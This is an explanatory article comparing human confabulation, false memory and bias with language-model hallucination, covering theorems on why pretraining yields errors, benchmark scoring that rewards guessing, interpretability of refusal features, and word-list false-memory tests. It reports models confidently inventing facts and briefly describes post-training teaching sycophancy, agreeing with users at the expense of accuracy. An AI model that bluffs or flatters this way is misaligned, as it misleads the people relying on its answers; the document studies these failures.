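# Confabulation, confident error and inherited bias in people and language models

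## What do confabulation, hallucination and bias mean in people and in models?

Confabulation is a false statement that a person produces to fill a gap in knowledge or memory, without intending to deceive. Neurologists know it as a symptom of brain damage, and psychologists have extended the word to healthy people who sincerely give made-up reasons for their choices. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce plausible false statements and present them as fact. Computer scientists usually call these hallucinations. Bias is a tendency for errors or judgements to lean the same way, which comes from habits of thought in people and largely from patterns in the training text in models. Because people and models can produce such similar outputs, researchers have borrowed freely from psychology to describe models, but they disagree about how much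 the borrowed terms explain.

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the letters came from.

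Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, describe CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. When a doctor asked how her illness began, she said she had a sore throat and couldn't swallow, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother called the doctor. Her story sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know her age. They compare it with the true account of a 33-year-old woman who remembered the headache and vomiting at the onset of her meningitis, and note that a listener who knew nothing about either woman could not tell which of them was confabulating. A reader who has never seen the letters PGGB is in much the same position.

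### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

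P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given".

The model learns these probabilities in training. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so repeating a claim thousands of times makes the model more likely to produce it, whether it is a fact or a myth.

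Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers adjust the parameters further, using sample conversations, people's preferences between rival answers, and scored tasks. At this stage they can teach abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". They can also accidentally teach sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. People are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, suggest that raters with this bias may reward a model for confirming their beliefs, true or not.

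The last step is choosing a token. Suppose a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the second candidate comes up three times in ten. Developers adjust the draw with two settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With top-p at 0.8, only the first two candidates stay in the draw, because their original probabilities add up to 0.9.

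This is why the same question can get different answers. The answers vary more when the probability is spread more widely. Training text repeats the capital of France so often that the model assigns nearly all the probability to one name, but for an obscure birthday the probability is spread over many dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

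### Errors that change and errors that stay

The birthday is an arbitrary error, a wrong answer that changes when someone asks the same question again. A model can also make a consistent error, giving the same wrong answer each time. For example, if its training text ends before an election that changes the government, it will probably keep naming the old prime minister unless it searches the web. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) traces persistent falsehoods like this to outdated information, flawed sources, biases and myths in the training data.

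Errors are compared by meaning, since wording varies from one draw to the next. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent only if the greedy answer and 15 more drawn at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing. This standard is strict, because a wrong answer that a model gives on 95% of independent draws has only a 46% chance of appearing 15 times in a row (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). The label therefore depends partly on how many answers the experimenter draws.

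The label also doesn't identify the cause of an error. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered either 2 or 3, though the word has one. The error was arbitrary in that the answer varied, but the model was wrong every time, and the likely cause is a permanent feature of the system rather than missing information about the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to the way models represent text as tokens instead of letters.

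Bias can exist without any single answer being false. If "nurse" appears mostly with "she" in the training text, a model will tend to continue a story about an unnamed nurse with "she". No single story is mistaken, so the bias is visible only across many of them. Berberette and colleagues classify this as a form of the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging how common or important something is by how easily it comes to mind.

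People and models can state arbitrary and consistent errors with equal confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy.

### The dispute over names

Even people who accept the term "hallucination" define it differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reserves it for plausible but false statements. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes from a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, counts any false information a model outputs. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to restrict the word to confident errors, so a wrong answer that follows "I'm not sure, but maybe…" would not count. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues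 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to using the word "hallucination" for language models. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, such as a voice that nobody else hears. A language model has no sensory experience, so it cannot hallucinate in this sense. They prefer "confabulation", which describes a mistaken reconstruction influenced by existing knowledge, expectations and context. The term implies neither perception nor consciousness, but they concede that fewer people understand it.

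The objection to "hallucination" is sound, and Kalai and colleagues grant in their preprint that the model's error has little to do with human perception, though they keep the familiar word. The case for using "confabulation" instead is weaker. Smith and colleagues associate confabulation with damage to the right hemisphere and liken a model to a left hemisphere working alone, yet Dalla Barba and La Corte count lesions in more than 20 brain regions among confabulating patients and find no specific site. Smith and colleagues also suggest that false details arise because a model's output is probabilistic. Sampling explains why the birthday kept changing, but not why the model had such trouble producing the right one. Greedy decoding would have produced the same date each time, most likely also a wrong one.

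Confabulation in the clinical sense is also sincere. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. He believed what he said. For Bortolotti, someone who makes a claim they know to be baseless is lying or deceiving, not confabulating. She would also define confabulation by poor grounding rather than falsehood, because a confabulator may be right by luck, though most such claims are false. Healthy people confabulate too. In choice blindness, for instance, they fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for another, and often defend the option they didn't choose.

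Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that models produce bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. In a passage reprinted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and need not say anything false. Hicks and colleagues think the term fits because a model cannot care about truth and its designers built it to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact. One advantage of their label is that it covers right answers as well as wrong ones, since a model produces both by the same token-by-token procedure.

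The argument that chatbots bullshit is weakest on intent. Frankfurt's bullshitter is trying to deceive his audience about his purpose, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in a published *Correction* (2024), are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all. The argument then rests entirely on indifference to truth, and post-training makes that indifference less than complete, since developers score some tasks for correctness and adjust the model accordingly. One can reply that being rewarded for correct answers is not the same as caring about truth. This seems right about the model's motives, if it has any, but it is little help in predicting how often the model's answers will be false.

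The disagreement is partly about which person to compare a model with. Kalai and colleagues compare it with a student who bluffs in an exam. The student has little confidence in the answer but hands it in anyway, so the bluff is not confabulation by Bortolotti's definition. Henry, by contrast, did not doubt what he said. Whether a model is more like the student or Henry depends on whether anything inside it indicates that the answer is a guess, which only experiments can settle.

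Researchers use "confabulation" for different kinds of model error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their method measures how much the meanings of a model's repeated answers vary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one under identical instructions. They exclude common misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) follows the same usage. Kim and colleagues instead define a confabulation as a confident error that no rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting corrects. The sotorasib error would not count under their definition, because the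 model sometimes answers correctly, but a misconception that persists through all these changes would. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal is an author of both their paper and the 2024 one. *ReFACT* (2025) uses "confabulation" for fluent, coherent text with subtle factual errors, such as "your RNA" where the original had "your DNA".

Because usage varies, "arbitrary" and "consistent" are safer words for describing patterns of error. "Confabulation" can then keep its older meaning of filling a gap with a falsehood, whether in a person or a model.

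### What "shared" can mean

People and models may share a failure's outward pattern, statistical cause, internal mechanism or remedy. The claim that they share the failure can be true in one of these respects and false in another.

An outward pattern is the easiest to establish, because the answers alone are enough evidence. CA and the three chatbots each gave a specific, plausible reply where "I don't know" would have been better. Most of the parallels that Berberette and colleagues draw are of this kind. When they asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, for the source of something it had just written, it cited a paper that does not exist. They compare this to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but forgets where it came from. Later models have made similar mistakes. In Kalai and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation.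 But a person with source amnesia once had a source, and an invented reference is not evidence that the model ever had one.

If errors in people and models had a shared statistical cause, any learner would make them because of the problem itself, whatever it was made of. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues base their account of hallucination on facts like birthdays, and they stress that the analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or a particular kind of neural network. It does assume that developers have fitted the system to the distribution of its training text. People don't learn that way, or not only that way, so applying the analysis to them needs a separate argument.

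The strongest claim is that people and models confabulate through the same internal mechanism. Dalla Barba and La Corte observe that confabulating patients keep at least part of the hippocampus, a brain structure essential to memory, while patients who lose it entirely on both sides have amnesia but do not confabulate. A model has no hippocampus, so for the mechanism to be shared, some part of the network would have to do an equivalent job and fail in an equivalent way. Kim and colleagues favor the clinical word but hold that models work through fundamentally different mechanisms and show only analogous patterns. Even within models, according to Farquhar and colleagues, the same "symptom" can come from arbitrary guessing, bad training data or a systematic failure of reasoning.

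The same remedy can reduce confident errors in people and models even if the errors have different causes. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −L for a wrong answer. A candidate who has a probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, which is more than zero only if p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. Examiners have long used such penalties on students. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the questions that developers use to test models, and the four models they tried abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. The penalty works only if the candidate has some estimate of p and responds to the score. A student and a model can both meet those conditions even if they have nothing else in common. CA voiced no doubt about her sore throat, so a penalty for wrong answers would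 probably not have changed what she said.

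## Why do language models state facts they do not know?

Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text, and where that text lacks a fact, the model can only produce something that looks like one. Post-training could teach it to abstain, but developers mostly judge models on tests that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". The paper proves theorems about pretraining, while its account of post-training is an argument about incentives.

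### Writing and judging

The theorems relate writing valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. A language model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every text, and a high probability can count as a judgment of "valid". If the model can't tell valid texts from errors in this way, it will also write errors.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest containing errors, and assume that the training text is all valid. They then imagine a test. Half of it consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half consists of errors, drawn with equal chances. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. Theorem 1 holds for any language model:

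err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes contains an error.
- m is the share of the test that the model misjudges.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For a birthday it is small, since one date is right and 364 are wrong.
- δ is a calibration gap. Add up the probability that the model gives to all the texts above the threshold, do the same with their true probability in the source, and take the difference.

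Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. This classification is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

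The proof has two cases. Each error that the model classifies as valid makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the valid texts that the model classifies as errors make up a share s of the source, they make up s/2 of the test. In a calibrated model, texts below the threshold also make up a share s of the output. Valid texts can account for very little of that share, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

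Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The training loss for each text that occurs is −log(probability), so it is higher for texts the model gave a lower probability. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss, and if it gave too little, scaling them up would. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero. This is a weak kind of calibration, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have it too.

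The theorem allows for models that never err, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only recites its training text. But both are badly calibrated. The reciting model gives no probability to valid texts it hasn't seen, so its δ is as large as those texts' share of the source. Pretraining steers models away from both because they predict new text poorly. Cleaning the training data wouldn't prevent the errors the theorem describes, since they come from what the data leave out. Falsehoods in real training text cause further errors.

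### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can memorise those in its training text but can only guess the rest. How often it has to guess depends on how many birthdays are missing from the text. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the text itself to estimate how many are missing.

Suppose a collector catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only specimen of their species in the catch. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 200/1,000, or 20%. The estimate treats the next butterfly like one picked at random from the catch, which has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 999.

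If the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthdays from the same source will be ones the model has never seen. If it guesses these, it will get nearly all of them wrong. The model may have memorised all 200 birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the text.

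Kalai and colleagues prove this as Theorem 3. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The proof turns on the independence of the facts. Nothing in the training data depends on a birthday that isn't there, so one may imagine drawing the true date at random after training has finished, when it is too late for the model to fit it.

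The third term shrinks slowly. With 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, which makes the bound worthless. The 20% figure above therefore illustrates the proportion and is not a guarantee. With 10 million examples the term falls to about 0.04. If a fifth of those examples appear only once, a calibrated model must have an error rate of at least about 15%. The bound can't be raised much, because a learner that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest is calibrated and has an error rate of at most sr plus a small correction.

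This learner also shows why examples of abstention in the pretraining text aren't enough. Suppose 30% of the answers to birthday questions in the text are "I don't know." Asked for a birthday it has never seen, the learner abstains 30% of the time and makes up a date the other 70%. It has copied how often people abstain without learning to abstain whenever it lacks the fact.

Country capitals are different because the training text repeats each of them many times. Their singleton rate, sr, is close to zero, so the theorem sets no minimum on errors, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though few real references should appear only once, since authors, publishers and databases all repeat them. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so these errors don't contradict it, but they must have another cause. Kalai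 and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Kalai and colleagues class this as an error due to a poor model, along with miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 miscounted them, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The researchers assume the two models had similar training data. Missing facts therefore explain the birthday errors, but not every confident falsehood.

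The setting is also highly simplified. Theorem 3 assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples and that each has a single answer, independent of the other answers. Each response is counted as right, wrong or an abstention, so a biography with one false detail counts the same as one with ten. Kalai and colleagues report that a later experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

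### Why guessing survives post-training

Neither theorem implies that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. A model that loses calibration is no longer guaranteed to make errors. They also describe a system that could never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". In a talk presenting this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

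They attribute this to how tests are scored. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If the test measures only accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, answering scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better.

As derived earlier, when a wrong answer carries a penalty of L, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so even a birthday picked at random, with its 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worth submitting. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under any right-or-wrong scoring without a penalty, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

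Students face the same calculation. On a multiple-choice exam with four options and no negative marking, a student who knows nothing should still answer every question, for an average of a quarter of a point each. If each wrong answer loses a third of a point, the threshold for answering is 25% and blind guessing gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance and should still guess. The Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE deduct marks for errors or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Developers judge models mainly by exams, but people, as Kalai and colleagues note, also learn outside them, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment.

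"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten influential benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, treat abstention. The benchmarks came from four leaderboards, two of them consulted in June 2025. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, where another model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply, which may contain hallucinations, gets 5 or 6.

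Two OpenAI models show what this scoring can hide. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues recorded these results:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

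By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model in the first two rows, though it made more than three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 per error, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. The last two rows indicate that GPT-5-mini did not know less than o4-mini. When it was instructed to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so it had mostly been right to abstain. GPT-5-mini would still have done poorly under the penalty. It was right on only 43% of the questions it chose to answer, so it would have scored higher by answering none.

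The benchmark survey is good evidence that the usual tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests cause models to guess, because it doesn't measure how much benchmark scores influence training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models with those scores in mind. That is plausible, but GPT-5-mini doesn't fit the argument well. OpenAI, which employs or has employed three of the four authors, released the model even though it declined to answer most of SimpleQA and lost accuracy as a result. Developers can evidently resist the incentive. Web search doesn't remove it either, because some searches find nothing and a guess still scores better than no answer.

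### Going beyond the training text

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that even if calibration makes a pretrained model hallucinate, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid the problem. They use an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 and which leaves out questions and abstentions. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data.

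A model with an innovation rate of zero can't hallucinate in this framework, because all its training data are true. A model with any higher rate almost certainly does. With a probability of at least 1 − d,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d|U|))

where K is the largest number of facts there could be and |U| is the number of statements missing from the training data. The formula applies when d is between K/|U| and 1. Say there is at most one fact for every million unseen statements, and set d at 1%. The bracket is then 0.9999, so practically everything new that the model produces is false.

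The argument assumes that facts are rare among all possible statements and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements therefore puts nearly all of it on falsehoods. If it concentrates that probability on one new statement instead, it does no better than chance at selecting a true one. More training data doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The 2024 theory needed an extra assumption to rule that out.

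The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but fails for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum that nobody has written before. The framework also treats a statement as true only if it is in the source, so anything absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. Das and Srivastava acknowledge these simplifications and tested a looser case. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The researchers and four language models then judged whether the new sentences these models wrote could pass as reviews. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But a sentence can pass as a review without being true, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

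### Familiar and unfamiliar names

These theories do not describe what happens inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for what determines whether it answers or abstains. They traced how features affect one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that researchers can match to a concept, such as basketball.

When run as a plain text predictor, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The chat format alone seems to activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining to answer appears to be the default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and features for familiar names suppress it. Michael Jordan's name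 activates the familiar-name features, which weaken the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

To check this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes used words that suggested uncertainty.

A familiar name can also stop a model from abstaining when it lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. This complements the statistical account, because a name may appear thousands of times in the training text while a given fact about the person appears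 once or never. Checking whether the name is familiar won't reveal whether the model knows the fact.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Later work on other models gives firmer support for the role of familiarity than for the default refusal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) finds an internal signal in the Bielik family of Polish models that separates well-known people and places from obscure real ones. The signal scores between 0.97 and 1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reflects familiarity rather than the reliability of the model's answers, though the evidence for that distinction comes only from athletes.

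Models vary widely in how often they abstain. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects. Some often replied that they didn't know, while others always produced a confident-looking biography. If the models that always answered have a default refusal at all, it doesn't show in their answers.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small open models and found that one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, did close to the opposite of what Anthropic described. The 784 test questions included 153 obscure ones whose answers had probably been in the training text, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen got about two-thirds of these wrong and never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of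 those questions named a year. Qwen was apparently responding to signs that a question was too recent, and had no similar response to older facts it lacked.

Kazei could also push the model's internal state in a direction that made every reply begin like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies became full refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state produced the same proportion of refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the right answers intact, so the direction seems to control how a reply opens rather than what the model knows. Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up, and concludes that the ordinary answering process produces an invented answer when the fact is missing.

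This is a single-author preprint in which Qwen graded its own answers, though a second model agreed with all 30 of the grades it checked. The conflict with Anthropic's result may also be smaller than it looks. Haiku invented a sport too when it ran as a plain text predictor, so pretraining probably produces a model that guesses, and post-training has to add a default refusal. Developers do this to different degrees. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, whereas the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

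## Are a model's invented facts like human false memories?

When a model lacks a fact and makes one up, it most resembles patients who unknowingly fill gaps in their memory and healthy people who remember things that never happened. Psychologists have studied both for decades. In 2025 and 2026, several groups gave language models a standard test for false memories, and their results seem to contradict each other.

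### Confabulation in patients

Korsakoff's syndrome develops from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking, and causes profound amnesia. Patients struggle to form new memories of events and can lose their memories of the 20 or 30 years before the illness, though *Thiamine Deficiency Induced Neurochemical, Neuroanatomical, and Neuropsychological Alterations* notes that they recall earlier events better than recent ones. CA, the 67-year-old who said a sore throat had kept her from school, may have been describing a real childhood illness.

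Korsakoff was the first to describe confabulation, and later doctors sorted it into types. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this history from Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dream-like spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory. The terms most used today, provoked and spontaneous confabulation, come from Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Provoked confabulations are wrong answers to direct questions and tend to be brief, while spontaneous ones arise without a question and are often elaborate. Some false memories cover whole days, and *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who says she spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital.

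*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* outlines two explanations of confabulation. According to the temporality theory, which applies mainly to spontaneous confabulations, these are true memories that the patient has placed at the wrong time. According to the strategic retrieval hypothesis, which applies mainly to provoked confabulations, they result from searching a deficient memory for an answer. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe an "editor" that normally checks the results of such a search by comparing a retrieved memory with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task. If this check fails, the person says whatever the search produced. Patients can also lose track of where a memory came from and mistake something they imagined for something that happened.

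Researchers don't agree on the causes of confabulation, and one patient can have several. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes AB, a heavy drinker whose vivid confabulations lasted for weeks. About a month after she entered hospital, her doctors found cervical cancer and concluded it had contributed. AB confabulated about general knowledge as well as her own life, so she is a closer match than CA for a model that gets facts about the world wrong.

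Some model errors resemble what these theories describe. A model that names a former prime minister as the current one gives an answer that used to be true, like a patient who places an old memory in the present. But the model's training text ended before the change of government, whereas the patient lived through the years she has lost track of. The failed editor has a closer counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could suppress the default refusal to answer. This mechanism is much cruder than an editor because it doesn't compare the answer with anything.

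### Healthy memory also reconstructs

In 1973 John Dean, formerly President Nixon's counsel, testified to the Senate committee investigating Watergate. He gave a very detailed account of his conversations with Nixon, including a meeting on 15 September 1972 that was relevant to how much the president knew. Dean did not know that Nixon had taped the conversations.

In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts. Dean was basically right about the cover-up, but he tended to remember his own role as more central than it was. He also often got even the gist of a conversation wrong unless he had rehearsed it in advance or its content had come up repeatedly.

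Repetition helps models too, which is why they do better on capitals than on obscure birthdays. But Dean's account, however distorted, started from meetings he had attended, while a model asked for a birthday it has never seen has no trace of that birthday to distort. Dean's errors are more like those of a model that has seen the relevant facts and combines them wrongly, as Haiku did when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write.

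The wording of a question can also add details to a memory. Witnesses asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other may remember broken glass that wasn't there. De Boer and colleagues compare this with asking a model to explain why vaccines cause autism, which presents a false premise as fact. In both cases the question produces the error, but it can also change the witness's memory from then on, whereas answering doesn't change the model's parameters.

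### The word-list test

The standard laboratory test for false memories is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott test. The experimenter chooses a common word, such as "sleep", and lists 15 words associated with it, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", but leaves out "sleep" itself. Participants study several such lists, then see one word at a time and say whether it was on any of them. Some of these words were on the lists, some are new and unrelated, and some are the missing words, which psychologists call critical lures.

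People often accept the missing words, and many say they remember them from the lists. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, put the human rate at about 55%, while de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, cite a rate of 70% for the lists they used. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found that some misled far more people than others. One explanation is that people keep the gist of a list and lose the exact words, so any word that fits the gist seems familiar. Another is that each studied word activates its associates in memory, and "sleep" is associated with every word on its list.

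De Langis and colleagues gave the test to six open models from 2024. They put 12 lists in the first message of a conversation, asked about 168 words one by one, and repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt. The three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, correctly rejected 98.9% to 100% of the missing words. Among the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B accepted 20% of the missing words and none of the unrelated ones, a weak form of the human error. Qwen2 7B accepted 32% of the missing words but also 33% of the unrelated ones, so its errors did not depend on meaning.

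Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists. It recognised every studied word and accepted 11.4% of the missing words and 5.3% of the unrelated ones. They call this highly consistent with the human effect. The effect goes in the same direction, but the model's rate for missing words is only about a fifth of the lowest human rate. Eight lists have only eight missing words, so if each run tested each of them once, the gap between the two percentages is about half a word per run. Two smaller open models rejected every missing word.

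The human-like result in *The Geometry of Forgetting* comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than writing answers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, similarity can be measured by how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. In this version of the test, the system "recognises" a word if its embedding is similar enough to the average embedding of the studied words. Barman and colleagues set the threshold high enough to exclude every unrelated word, and the system still accepted the missing word for 14 of the 24 published lists (58.3%).

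They stress that they tuned nothing to get this result, but the close match with the human rate depends on the threshold they chose, since a lower one would accept more missing words. The finding that missing words passed more often than unrelated words is more robust, because it held across a wide range of thresholds.

In a second paper, *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) prove that a threshold alone can't always solve the problem. Suppose a system scores each word with a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates, and the embedding of "sleep" is the average of those of "bed", "rest" and "dream". The score of "sleep" is then the average of their three scores, so any threshold that accepts all three must accept "sleep" too. If "sleep" is a distance δ from that average, it is still guaranteed to pass as long as every studied word clears the threshold by more than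 δ (with the weights scaled to length one). The threshold behind the 0.583 can't have met this condition for every list, since it rejected ten of the missing words.

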